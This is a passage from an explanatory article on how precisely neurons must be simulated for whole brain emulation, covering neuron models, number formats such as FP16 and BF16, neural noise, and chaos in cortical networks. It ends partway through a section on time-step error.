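# How precisely neurons must be simulated, and what that means for brain emulation timelines

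## What is brain emulation, and where does precision enter?

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. The plan is to scan a brain's structure in fine detail, turn the scan into equations and numbers, and run these on a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom described a roadmap in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), after a 2007 workshop at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and later writers still use their vocabulary. Nobody has emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues surveyed the field in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) and found meaningful progress only in small animals such as worms, fruit flies and larval zebrafish.

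Precision matters because a brain has so many parts. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a synapse-by-synapse model of the human brain has around 10^15 pieces, so one extra bit per piece adds about 125 terabytes of memory. If a brain can be simulated with low-precision numbers, the emulation can run on a much smaller computer. The amount of biological detail in the model also affects how large a computer it needs, often by a larger factor than precision does.

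### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. Branching fibres called dendrites collect signals from other neurons and carry them to the cell body, or soma. A single fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's own signal to other cells through contacts called synapses. Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick (2001) report in *Nerve Cells* that human neurons each receive between 1 and about 100,000 synaptic inputs.

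At rest, the inside of a neuron is at about −65 millivolts (mV) relative to the outside. If the voltage climbs to a threshold some 20 to 30 mV above rest, the neuron fires a spike, or action potential, which is a pulse of about 100 mV that lasts one or two milliseconds and travels down the axon. The textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, gives these figures and notes that the spikes of any one neuron look alike. The neuron therefore conveys information through the number and timing of its spikes, not their shape.

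Most synapses are chemical. An arriving spike makes the end of the axon release neurotransmitter molecules, which cross a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the receiving cell, opening channels that let ions in. This shifts the receiving cell's voltage, upwards at an excitatory synapse and downwards at an inhibitory one. A single excitatory input raises the voltage by about 1 mV, so some 20 to 50 spikes have to arrive within a short window before the cell fires. The strength of a synapse's effect is called its synaptic weight. Weights change with activity, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Long-term memory depends on these changes, so a copy of somebody's brain has to get that person's weights roughly right.

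### Emulation against simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish simulation from emulation, though many people use the words interchangeably. For them, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics behind them, at some suitable level of description. In their formal version, a system has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same input, it gives the same output within a tolerance. It emulates the first if its update rule is also the same as f, apart from a relabelling of the states.

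Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues add that a model can be an emulation without being a faithful one, since it can have the right kinds of parts and still predict badly. They reserve the words "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons.

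### Levels of detail

The precision required then depends on which level of description is suitable. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, adapting a scheme John Fiala proposed at the workshop. From level 4 to level 10, each level includes everything in the previous level and adds to it.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
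| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Regions as functional modules, and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes, firing properties, changing synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
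| 7 | Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | The forms that assembled proteins take |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where these assemblies sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

In an informal poll at the workshop, answers centred on levels 4 to 6. At level 4 a neuron is a unit that receives weighted inputs and spikes. Level 5 adds the electrical behaviour of the membrane, usually with separate voltages for separate parts of the cell, and level 6 adds some of the chemistry in each part. Two participants were more hopeful about simpler models, and two thought that early emulations might need elements from level 8 or 9. Fiala thought that level 4 is the least that could capture what is specific to an individual, but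 that ion channels, chemical signalling inside cells and the randomness of synapses probably push the requirement to level 6 or deeper. The poll covered only a small group already interested in the project, so it is a reason to look hardest at these levels but not much more.

Emulation at any level of detail can work only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that its larger, slower processes do not depend on the details of the smaller, faster ones. A laser has this property, so physicists can predict its light accurately without following individual atoms. Turbulent fluids lack it. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no such cut-off between the atom and the whole organ.

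### A neuron as an equation

The plainest level-4 model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It is a point neuron, meaning that the entire cell has a single voltage. In *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a section of the *Neuronal Dynamics* textbook, the derivation treats the membrane as a capacitor, which stores charge, beside a resistor, through which charge leaks away. The result is

τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I

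where u is the voltage, u_rest its resting value, I the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance and τ a time constant of about 10 milliseconds in a typical neuron. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards rest and the second pushes it away. When u reaches the threshold, the program notes the time of a spike and resets u to a lower value. It makes no attempt to trace the spike's shape.

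A digital computer advances such an equation in steps of length Δt. The simplest update rule is

u_new = u + (Δt/τ) · [−(u − u_rest) + R · I]

For example, a cell might start at −60 mV, with a resting voltage of −65 mV, a threshold of −45 mV, and a steady input for which R · I is 25 mV. With a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, the bracket is −5 + 25 = 20 mV and the factor in front of it is 0.01, so the voltage rises by 0.2 mV to −59.8 mV. If a spike arrives in that step at a synapse with a weight of 1 mV, the program adds another 1 mV. It then checks whether the voltage has reached the threshold and moves on to the next step. With the steady input alone, this cell fires after about 14 milliseconds.

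Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley built a fuller model in 1952 from experiments on the giant axon of the squid. Their equations generate the spike, which the integrate-and-fire model only records. In *Hodgkin-Huxley Model*, Gerstner and Kistler (2002) describe three currents that cross the membrane: sodium, potassium and a leak. Three "gating variables", each with its own equation, govern how many of the sodium and potassium channels are open. A rise in voltage quickly opens sodium channels, and the sodium ions that flow in raise the voltage further. A slower gate then shuts the sodium channels while potassium flows out and lowers the voltage. The model has no explicit threshold but behaves as if it had one. A one-millisecond pulse of 7.0 microamperes per square centimetre sets off a full spike, while a pulse of 6.9 sets off none. So an error of under 2% can decide whether a cell fires, if it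 comes at the wrong moment.

Simulating this kind of biological detail takes a lot of computation. Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich of 5 floating-point operations per simulated millisecond for an integrate-and-fire neuron and 1,200 for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. Compartment models add more detail by dividing the cell into connected pieces, each with its own voltage and channels, with current flowing between neighbours. An input far out on a dendrite can then have a different effect from one near the soma, and a branch can produce its own local spike. Each compartment takes roughly as much computation as a whole point neuron, so a cell divided into thousands of compartments takes thousands of times more.

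### How a computer holds a number

Each voltage and weight in these models occupies a fixed number of bits. A floating-point number works like scientific notation. *Reduced-Precision Stochastic Simulation for Mathematical Biology* (Kimpson, Flegg and Flegg, 2026) gives its form as (−1)^s × 2^e × (1 + f). One bit gives the sign s. The exponent e sets the order of magnitude, so giving it more bits extends the range of sizes the format can hold. The fraction f supplies the significant digits, and more bits there bring neighbouring values closer together. A result that falls between two neighbouring values must be rounded to one of them, and the difference is the rounding error.

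A fixed-point number is a whole-number multiple of a fixed step, so the gap between neighbouring values is the same across the entire range, whereas in floating point it grows with the size of the number. Hopkins, Mikaitis and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic rounding and reduced-precision fixed-point arithmetic for solving neural ordinary differential equations*, worked with SpiNNaker, a computer for simulating spiking networks. Its processor cores handle only integers, and one of its main formats, s16.15, has a sign bit, 16 bits for the whole part and 15 for the fraction. A 32-bit integer adder also uses about a ninth of the energy and a thirtieth of the chip area of a 32-bit floating-point adder.

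| Format | Total bits | Bits after the sign | Largest value | Gap near 1 | Gap near 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 11 exponent, 52 fraction | 1.8 × 10^308 | 2.2 × 10^−16 | 7 × 10^−15 |
| FP32 | 32 | 8 exponent, 23 fraction | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^−7 | 4 × 10^−6 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 exponent, 10 fraction | 65,504 | 0.00098 | 0.031 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 exponent, 7 fraction | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.0078 | 0.25 |
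| s16.15 (fixed-point) | 32 | 16 whole, 15 fraction | just under 65,536 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |

The last column applies to the cell in the worked example, whose voltage starts at −60 mV. The closest BF16 values on either side are −59.75 and −60.25, so the first update gives −59.75 instead of −59.8, which is a harmless error. But the voltage rises more slowly as the cell charges, and once the rise per step drops to 0.125 mV, half the gap between BF16 values, rounding removes it entirely. The BF16 cell sticks at −52.5 mV and never fires, while the FP16 cell fires at almost the right time. Storing the voltage as a distance from rest keeps the numbers smaller and lets the BF16 cell climb further, but it still stalls just over 1 mV short of the threshold.

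Kimpson and colleagues describe this stagnation as a general hazard of adding small increments to a large running total. The usual fixes are to keep the total in a wider format or to use stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that make the average correct. A shorter time step follows the equation more closely but worsens the stagnation, because it shrinks each increment. With steps of 0.01 milliseconds, the BF16 cell's voltage would stay at −60 mV.

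### Three things called precision

So far precision has meant arithmetic precision, the number of bits in each stored value and each calculation. The word can also mean parameter accuracy, which is how close the model's values are to those of the real brain, or biophysical detail, which is how much of the neuron the model represents. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, distinguish how well a simulation solves its equations from how well those equations match the brain. Arithmetic precision and the length of the time step affect how well the equations are solved, while parameter accuracy and biophysical detail affect how well they match the brain. Hopkins and colleagues also separate the two sources of error in solving the equations. They measure arithmetic error by comparing a calculation with the same algorithm run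 in more precise arithmetic, without considering whether a better algorithm exists.

An example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a spike through a weak synapse raises the receiving cell's voltage by 0.10 mV, and a second spike soon afterwards has only half the effect because the synapse has used up some of its transmitter.

- **Good arithmetic only.** A modeller guesses the weight from the synapse's appearance, gets 0.30 mV, and stores it in FP64 as a constant. Every sum is correct to about fifteen digits. The synapse is three times too strong and never tires.
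- **Good parameters only.** Somebody has measured the weight correctly as 0.10 mV, but the model treats it as a constant and keeps the cell's voltage in BF16. Adding 0.10 to −60 gives −60 again after rounding, and the synapse has no effect.
- **Good detail only.** The model includes the depletion of transmitter, but starts from the wrong weight of 0.30 mV and runs in BF16. The first spike should add 0.30 mV and the second 0.15 mV. Starting from −60 mV, each comes out as 0.25 mV, and the depletion disappears in the rounding.

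More bits would fix only the second synapse. In practice, getting the parameters right may well be the harder problem. Some real synapses are "silent" because they lack a certain type of receptor, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that these look no different from working synapses in electron micrographs. They call estimating a model's parameters from images the hardest and least understood step in interpreting a scan. On how to divide a budget, Linssen and Koene say it is not clear in advance whether extra bits or twice as many compartments would improve a given model more.

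### What would count as success

How good each of these has to be depends on what the emulation is for. The arithmetic must be most precise if the model has to fire the same spikes as the original at the same times. A rounding error can shift a spike, and in a chaotic network one shifted spike changes the spikes that follow. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a model of a brain probably cannot meet their formal definition of simulation over long periods. They suggest a looser test, which requires only that the model's errors stay below the brain's own noise.

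A looser aim is to match statistics such as firing rates, rhythms and correlations between cells. Kimpson and colleagues applied this sort of test to simulated chemical reactions. They ran as many as 50,000 trajectories and compared the distribution of final states with that of a 64-bit reference. With reaction rates in 16 bits and running totals in 32, the distributions matched closely in all five of their models. The nearest equivalent in brain emulation is Sandberg and Bostrom's "functional brain emulation", which must produce activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep.

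Behaviour is a different kind of target. Sandberg and Bostrom's "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as humans do, but doesn't reproduce any particular person. Linssen and Koene would measure fidelity with a battery of tests across many skills, comparing the emulation with the original person or with typical brains. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, sets a still lower standard. He asks how much computing power is enough to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, without copying any particular brain. His estimates are therefore a poor guide to the computing power needed to emulate a person.

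Most people who talk of uploading have in mind preserving an individual. Sandberg and Bostrom require that the emulation's activity resemble that of the original brain more than that of any other, and that it keep most of the original's memories and skills. If the original is an animal, someone who knew it should be able to recognise it. They set aside three further criteria, concerning social roles, conscious experience and personal identity. Preserving an individual probably requires less precise arithmetic than reproducing exact spikes, since a person remains the same person when a few spikes come late. But it places far greater demands on the parameters, because a model with typical human weights might pass every general test of behaviour without having any particular person's memories. Linssen and Koene note that manual checks of the wiring map of a fruit fly larva's brain suggest the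 reconstruction missed some synapses. In a human emulation, they warn, such omissions could erase memories and look like amnesia, and extra bits in the arithmetic would not bring the memories back.

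## How much error do a brain's own noise and chaos allow?

Neurons respond differently each time an experimenter repeats the same situation. Some of this variation is random, so nobody can expect an emulation to reproduce it. If rounding shifts a cell's voltage by less than the cell's own noise does, more precise arithmetic may not improve the emulation. Working out how many bits are enough requires knowing how large the noise is and how rounding errors build up. Networks of neurons can also magnify very small errors, which limits what any number of bits can achieve.

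### Where the noise comes from

One source of noise is the ion channels in the membrane. A channel is a protein that flips randomly between open and closed states because of thermal motion, and *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* reports that each flip takes less than a microsecond. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations assume that the fraction of open channels changes smoothly, which is accurate only when there are many channels. If each channel is open half the time, the open fraction fluctuates by about 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 channels and by about 5 points with 100. In the thinnest axons, a single sodium channel opening by chance can set off a spike.

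Synapses are usually a larger source of noise, because an arriving spike often releases no transmitter. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) give the chance of release at a single synapse between two large cortical cells as about 50% in tissue slices and about 10% in the living brain. If a synapse releases either one packet of transmitter or nothing, the standard deviation of its effect from spike to spike equals the average effect at a 50% chance of release and is three times the average at 10%. The packets also differ in size, which adds a little more variation.

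A cell also receives a constant background of spikes from the rest of the brain. Much of this input may carry signals from other regions or reflect how alert the animal is, even though it looks like noise in a recording from one neuron. An emulation of the whole brain has to compute these spikes, so a modeller can't count them towards the error allowance. The allowance includes only the variation that would remain if the brain started from the same state and received the same input.

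*The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision* compares several sources of noise in a detailed model of a neuron from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. Unreliable release of neurotransmitter scattered the cell's spikes by 2.5 milliseconds (ms) on average (range 1 to 7 ms). Differences in the size of neurotransmitter packets scattered them by 0.03 to 0.6 ms, and noise from ion channels by 0.02 to 0.15 ms. With all the noise sources included, the scatter was about 3 ms.

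Nolte and colleagues found much the same order in a network, using a detailed model of a small block of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. Synaptic noise alone made two runs drift apart almost as fast as all the noise sources together, while channel noise alone took much longer. But only 1,137 of the cells had randomly opening channels, so the comparison may understate their importance. *Spike Timing and Reliability in Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* attributes about half of the timing precision that cells lost under noise to their channels. *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* ranks synaptic noise first and channel noise second. That ranking seems fairly safe, but the size of the gap between the two is uncertain.

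*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) estimates that noise unrelated to any stimulus moves a neuron's voltage by 2.2 to 4.5 mV, which is two to four times the effect of a typical excitatory input. The estimate combines recordings from the whisker area of living rats' cortex with a theoretical analysis. It includes the network's amplification of small disturbances, so the noise that arises within one cell should be smaller.

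### When spike times are precise

A noisy brain can still produce precisely timed spikes. In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) injected current into neurons in slices of rat cortex, using drugs to suppress synaptic activity. When they held the current constant for 0.9 seconds, the timing of the first spike varied by about 0.6 ms between trials, but the timing of the last varied by about 31 ms. When they added rapid fluctuations resembling synaptic input and replayed the identical waveform, the cells fired in almost the same pattern on each trial. Most responses were precise to 1 or 2 ms, and every cell could achieve a precision better than 1 ms. Spike generation therefore adds little noise. Mainen and Sejnowski acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show how much precision unreliable synapses would take away.

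The difference between the two currents arises because a spike's timing error is roughly the voltage error divided by the speed at which the voltage is rising when it reaches the threshold. If the voltage rises by 1 mV per millisecond, an error of 0.5 mV shifts the spike by 0.5 ms. If it rises by only 0.05 mV per millisecond, the same error shifts the spike by 10 ms. In the hippocampal model, the scatter likewise ranged from 0.2 ms when the voltage approached the threshold steeply to 10 ms when it approached slowly. The same rule applies to rounding errors, so they shift spikes most when the cell's own noise does too.

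For certain inputs, however, a small error changes the whole spike pattern. *Multiple Spike Time Patterns Occur at Bifurcation Points of Membrane Potential Dynamics* describes an experiment in which researchers gradually strengthened a fluctuating current. Spike times stayed stable over a wide range of strengths, then shifted sharply at particular values, called bifurcation points. Near these points, the real cells also switched between several patterns from one trial to the next. A rounding error near a bifurcation point can change the simulated pattern, but usually to one the cell might have produced anyway.

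Some circuits in living animals are much more precise than London and colleagues' estimate might suggest. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice that were feeling for objects with their whiskers. Over 70% of the spikes came in millisecond-scale windows after a touch, and the responses often varied as little as is theoretically possible. In singing zebra finches, certain neurons in the forebrain fire a brief burst at the same point in every song, to within about a millisecond.

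Hearing demands even more precision, because neurons early in the auditory pathway carry information in the timing of individual spikes. People locate sounds partly by differences of tens of microseconds in when a sound reaches each ear. A simulation that places every spike on a 0.1 ms grid would lose these differences, no matter how many bits it used for the voltage. It would need shorter steps in those circuits, or a way to calculate when spikes occur between steps. In some cells of the auditory cortex, a short tone evokes one spike or none, according to *Synaptic Basis for the Generation of Response Variation in Auditory Cortex*. In those cells, an error that adds or removes a spike changes the entire response.

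Such precision is possible even with synapses that fail most of the time. *Neural variability, or lack thereof* suggests that the failures are largely independent, so they average out when a neuron combines many inputs. With 100 independent inputs, the variation relative to the total is a tenth of what it is with one.

### The noise-floor argument

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest the looser test, that an emulation's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, in the first footnote of their roadmap. They observe that noise makes it impossible to predict exactly what a brain will do but does not prevent it from reaching meaningful states. An emulation with such small errors would behave in a way practically indistinguishable from something the original brain might have done.

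If the same brain were run twice from an identical state, its synapses would release transmitter on different occasions and the two runs would soon differ, but both would be valid. If a computer simulation had the same kind of noise plus a much smaller rounding error, nobody could tell from the three records which one was the simulation.

Nolte and colleagues carried out the first part of this thought experiment in their model. They saved its complete state, then resumed it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 ms, the two runs' voltages differed by more than half as much as those of unrelated runs. The two runs stayed slightly more alike than unrelated runs for about 400 ms. So in their model, noise determines within a fraction of a second which of many possible histories occurs.

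Small errors are tolerable only if they also behave like noise, averaging to zero and being independent from one synapse to the next. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 active inputs, each wrong by 0.01 mV. The errors add up to about 0.3 mV if their signs are random, but to 10 mV if every input is too strong, which is enough to take the cell halfway from rest to threshold.

The footnote covers errors in a model's parameters as well as in its calculations. Noise is a weaker reason to tolerate parameter errors, such as a badly measured synaptic weight, than calculation errors, such as rounding the voltage. A wrong weight is wrong in the same direction for every spike. The randomness of neurotransmitter release may hide the error in any one spike, but over thousands of spikes the randomness averages out and the error remains.

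### From millivolts to bits

A simple calculation shows roughly how many bits the argument implies. Take a range of 20 mV, the distance from rest to threshold in the earlier worked example, and assume noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 mV. If a computer rounds the voltage to the nearest multiple of a step q, the error lies anywhere between −q/2 and +q/2, and its standard deviation is q/√12. Setting this equal to the noise gives q = 1.73 mV. The range then contains about 11.5 steps, so

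bits = log₂(20 / 1.73) ≈ 3.5

This allows for a single rounding, whereas a simulation rounds at every time step. Suppose that each step lasts 0.1 ms and that the voltage decays towards rest with a time constant of 20 ms. A fraction 1 − 0.1/20 = 0.995 of the old error then survives each step, and a new error joins it. If the new errors have a typical size s and are independent, the accumulated error S settles where

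S² = 0.995² · S² + s²

The solution is S ≈ 10s. To keep the accumulated error at 0.5 mV, the rounding step must be ten times finer, about 0.17 mV. That takes another log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits, for a total of about 7. Shortening the time step to 0.01 ms would add another 1.7 bits, because the computer would round ten times as often before the errors faded.

These figures are illustrative. They apply to one voltage in a point neuron, with every other quantity exact, and assume that rounding errors are independent and unbiased. They also allow rounding error as large as the noise, so an emulation that includes simulated noise of the correct size would vary about 41% more than the real cell. Keeping the rounding error to a tenth of the noise would reduce this excess to 0.5% but would require 3.3 more bits, for a total of about 10.

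The level of noise is the least certain input. One check comes from Nolte and colleagues, who added a random current to every cell and varied its strength. The current had to move voltages by more than about 1 mV before it made runs diverge faster than synaptic noise already did. Independent rounding errors should act much like this current. The table repeats the calculation with this threshold, with London and colleagues' range, and with an imaginary cell with a tenth of the noise of the one above.

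| Standard deviation of the noise | Where the figure comes from | Bits for one rounding | Bits with accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 mV | Imaginary quiet cell | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 0.5 mV | Assumption in the worked example | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 1 mV | Threshold found by Nolte and colleagues | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| 2.2 mV | Low estimate by London and colleagues | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| 4.5 mV | High estimate by London and colleagues | 0.4 | 3.7 |

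A tenfold change in the noise changes the required precision by only 3.3 bits, so even a poor estimate of the noise is informative. Judged only by the size of its rounding errors, FP16 meets the 7-bit requirement near −60 mV, while BF16 narrowly misses it. But this comparison assumes unbiased errors, and stalled updates, like those of the BF16 cell that never fired, violate that assumption.

### Why extra bits cannot keep up with chaos

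In a chaotic system, two nearly identical states move apart exponentially. If the difference between them starts at d₀, then after a time t it is about

d(t) = d₀ · exp(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. The formula holds only while the difference is small. Each extra bit of precision halves the starting difference, so it delays the divergence by one doubling time, ln(2)/λ. At an assumed λ of 10 per second, that is about 0.07 seconds.

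Moving from FP32 to FP64 adds 29 significant bits, which delays the divergence by about 2 seconds. Keeping two runs from diverging for a minute would take nearly 870 bits per number. The extra precision would not make an emulation follow the original brain. A scan of preserved tissue does not record the voltage each cell had when the brain stopped working, so the initial error would be far larger than any rounding error in FP32.

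How chaotic a network is depends on how its neurons start their spikes. *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State* (Monteforte and Wolf, 2010) studied networks of theta neurons in which excitation and inhibition roughly cancel, as they seem to in the cortex. The theta neuron is a point model that includes the unstable upswing at the start of a spike. The networks were chaotic and lost about one bit of information about their earlier state per neuron per spike. Researchers estimate that a spike in the primary sensory areas of the cortex conveys about the same amount. If the cortex works the same way, it could hardly rely on long sequences of precisely timed spikes, and an emulation would not need to preserve them.

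*Reservoirs of Stability* (Monteforte and Wolf, 2011) found different behavior in networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons that inhibit one another under a constant outside drive. Very small disturbances died away, but deleting a single spike made the network diverge exponentially from its original course, at a rate of about 0.9 times the number of connections per neuron times the firing rate. With 1,000 connections per neuron and 10 spikes per second, the rate is about 9,000 per second, so the two courses are unrelated after a few milliseconds. The average firing rate barely changed, because one extra spike elsewhere made up for the missing one.

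Monteforte and Wolf picture the possible histories of such a network as a tangle of narrow "flux tubes". A disturbance fades unless it pushes the network out of its tube and onto a different history. The probability that a disturbance of size ε does this is 1 − exp(−ε/r), where r is the typical tube radius. This is about 10% when the disturbance is a tenth of the radius and 63% when it equals the radius.

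This suggests that enough bits would keep a simulation inside its tube forever, but a real brain would not stay in one tube for long, because its synapses fail constantly. Even the failure of a single synapse has some chance of pushing the network out of its tube, and this chance does not depend on the network's size. Larger networks also have narrower tubes, with a radius inversely proportional to the square root of the total number of connections. The networks in this part of the study had about 10 million connections, so if the scaling held up to a human brain with 10^15 synapses, the tubes would be 10,000 times narrower.

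Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024) connected these results in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* by building a neuron model with an adjustable spike onset. A sharper onset makes a cell more unstable as it begins to fire, but shortens this unstable period. As they sharpened the onset, the largest Lyapunov exponent rose, peaked and then fell. They call the behavior past the peak sparse chaos, in which long, nearly stable periods alternate with short bursts of strong error growth. A burst happens when an input arrives during the brief upswing of a cell that is about to fire. With a sharp enough onset, some networks stopped being chaotic.

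The pattern also appeared in a model of a cortical column with 77,169 neurons and about 285 million synapses. Firing rates and spike irregularity hardly changed as the onset sharpened, so two models can match on these statistics and still magnify errors very differently. Engelken and colleagues think real cortical cells lie in the sparse range. A modeller who finds that low precision is harmless in an integrate-and-fire network should repeat the test with more realistic spikes before trusting the result.

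### One extra spike in the cortex

Experiments in living animals confirm that cortical networks amplify small disturbances. London and colleagues found that adding one spike to a neuron in a rat's cortex led to about 28 more spikes in the cells that neuron contacts. They reasoned that a brain this sensitive must either carry information mainly in firing rates or generate very large, fast voltage changes that override the noise. They saw few such changes in their recordings, so they favoured firing rates. If they are right, an emulation mostly needs correct rates, and many small timing errors are harmless.

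Nolte and colleagues' model was just as sensitive. With all noise switched off, one extra spike made its activity diverge, and so did a tiny pulse of current that shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 ms. But some spike timing stayed consistent between runs when they supplied input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. For this input, they replayed spike trains that other researchers had recorded from rats' thalamus during whisker movements. The average correlation between the voltages of separate runs then varied between about 0.1 and 0.4, and a small group of cells fired at almost the same times in every run. The thalamus supplied no more than 7% of the connections in any of the layers they examined, so the cortical network must have strengthened the input's effect.

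An emulation should reproduce this reliable part of the activity. To test this, researchers could present the same stimulus many times to the animal and to the model, and check whether the same kinds of cells respond reliably, with a similar scatter. Matching one recorded trial spike for spike would be the wrong test, because even a second trial in the same animal would not match the first.

Chaos may not be the main explanation for cortical variability. In *The Dynamical Regime of Sensory Cortex*, Hennequin, Ahmadian and colleagues (2018) use stable dynamics, in which activity keeps returning to a state set by the stimulus, to explain patterns of variability in sensory areas. Small errors in such a network would tend to fade, so simulating it at low precision would be safer.

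It is also unclear how well an artificial spike represents a natural one. *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* (Farrell and Toyoizumi, 2026) discusses a recent experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues used light to trigger spikes in single neurons of living cortex. It was much easier to identify which neuron had fired from the activity of the surrounding cells when the spike was triggered than when it arose naturally. The cascades of activity that followed triggered and natural spikes also grew differently with the number of spikes. London and colleagues' figure of 28 may therefore not apply to the spikes a cortex produces by itself. Rounding errors will mostly trigger spikes in cells that were already about to fire, so their effects probably resemble those of natural spikes more closely, though nobody seems to have tested this.

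### Objections to the noise floor

Some neuroscientists think the brain uses its own noise. McDonnell and Abbott (2009) argue in *What is stochastic resonance?* that it would be more surprising if the brain did not exploit noise than if it did. In stochastic resonance, noise can help a cell detect a weak signal. Suppose a rhythmic input peaks 1 mV below a neuron's threshold. Without noise, the cell never fires. With moderate noise, it fires mostly near the peaks, so its spikes convey the rhythm, but too much noise obscures it. Other proposed uses of noise include preventing neurons from firing in step and helping the brain weigh probabilities.

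If noise is useful, an emulation has to include it, but that does not require more precise arithmetic. A random number generator can supply noise with the right statistics, and Nolte and colleagues used this method at all 36 million synapses of their model. Rounding errors are a poor substitute because they are determined by the numbers in the calculation and may have the wrong size or be biased in one direction. Including noise mainly adds computing time, since the program must draw a random number whenever a spike reaches a synapse.

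Biased rounding is a more serious problem because the errors don't partly cancel. If every step adds an error b in the same direction, the total settles at b/0.005, or 200 times b, with the same time step and decay as before. For independent errors, the factor was ten. In the worst case, each error is half a rounding step, so keeping the total within 0.5 mV requires rounding steps of 0.005 mV, or about 12 bits across the 20 mV range instead of 7. FP32 easily meets this standard, with a worst-case offset of about 0.0004 mV near −60 mV. Stochastic rounding would avoid the bias.

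The leak keeps the accumulated error finite. A stored synaptic weight may leak only over months, or not at all, so a biased error in it can keep growing. The 7-bit and 12-bit figures therefore can't be used to estimate the precision needed for learning.

The third worry is that tiny differences may matter over a lifetime. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* recounts experiments in which stimulating one neuron in a rodent's motor cortex moved a whisker, and stimulating one in the whisker area weakly but measurably affected behaviour. A single altered spike might therefore occasionally change a decision that shapes the person's life. But the brain's own noise can do this too. If someone could run the same biological brain twice, the two lives would probably diverge, and both would still belong to the right person. An emulation has to preserve what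 the person remembers and how likely they are to make each choice.

That reply works for random differences, but it doesn't cover a slow drift in the tendencies themselves. If a small bias in the arithmetic weakened the synapses holding a memory by 1% a month, the change on any one day would be far below the noise, but after ten years the synapses would have only 30% of their original strength. Real neurons have feedback that keeps their overall activity steady. A model that included this feedback would correct some kinds of drift, but it might not restore the pattern of weights that made up a particular memory. None of the simulations described here ran for anything like ten years. A direct test would run the same learning network at low and high precision for a long simulated time, then compare how much each version remembered.

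## How many bits does the arithmetic of a neuron model need?

The estimate of 7 to 12 bits covers a single voltage and assumes that rounding is the only numerical error. Simulating time in steps also introduces errors, which are often larger than the rounding errors and which extra bits don't reduce. A test of arithmetic precision has to separate the two kinds of error, or researchers may attribute a poor solver's errors to the number format.

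### Rounding error and time-step error

The cell in the earlier worked example starts at −60 mV and charges towards a threshold of −45 mV. Solving its equation exactly gives a firing time of 13.86 milliseconds (ms). The simple update rule, the forward Euler method, assumes the voltage rises at a constant rate within each step. With 0.1 ms steps, it makes the cell fire at 13.8 ms, about 0.06 ms early. Storing the voltage in FP32 shifts the firing time by at most 0.0004 ms, even if every rounding error is as large as possible and in the same direction. The time step therefore causes an error more than 100 times larger than rounding does.

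Halving the time step halves the Euler error but doubles the number of updates. A better solver gets more out of each step. A second-order Runge-Kutta method, for example, calculates the slope twice per step, and halving the step then cuts the error to about a quarter. The leaky integrate-and-fire equation even has an exact solution, as long as the input stays constant during the step:

u_new = u_∞ + (u − u_∞) · exp(−Δt/τ)

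Here u_∞ = u_rest + R · I is the voltage the cell would eventually reach. The exponential is constant, so the program can calculate it once in advance. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) used this method to simulate a small patch of cortex with 77,169 neurons.

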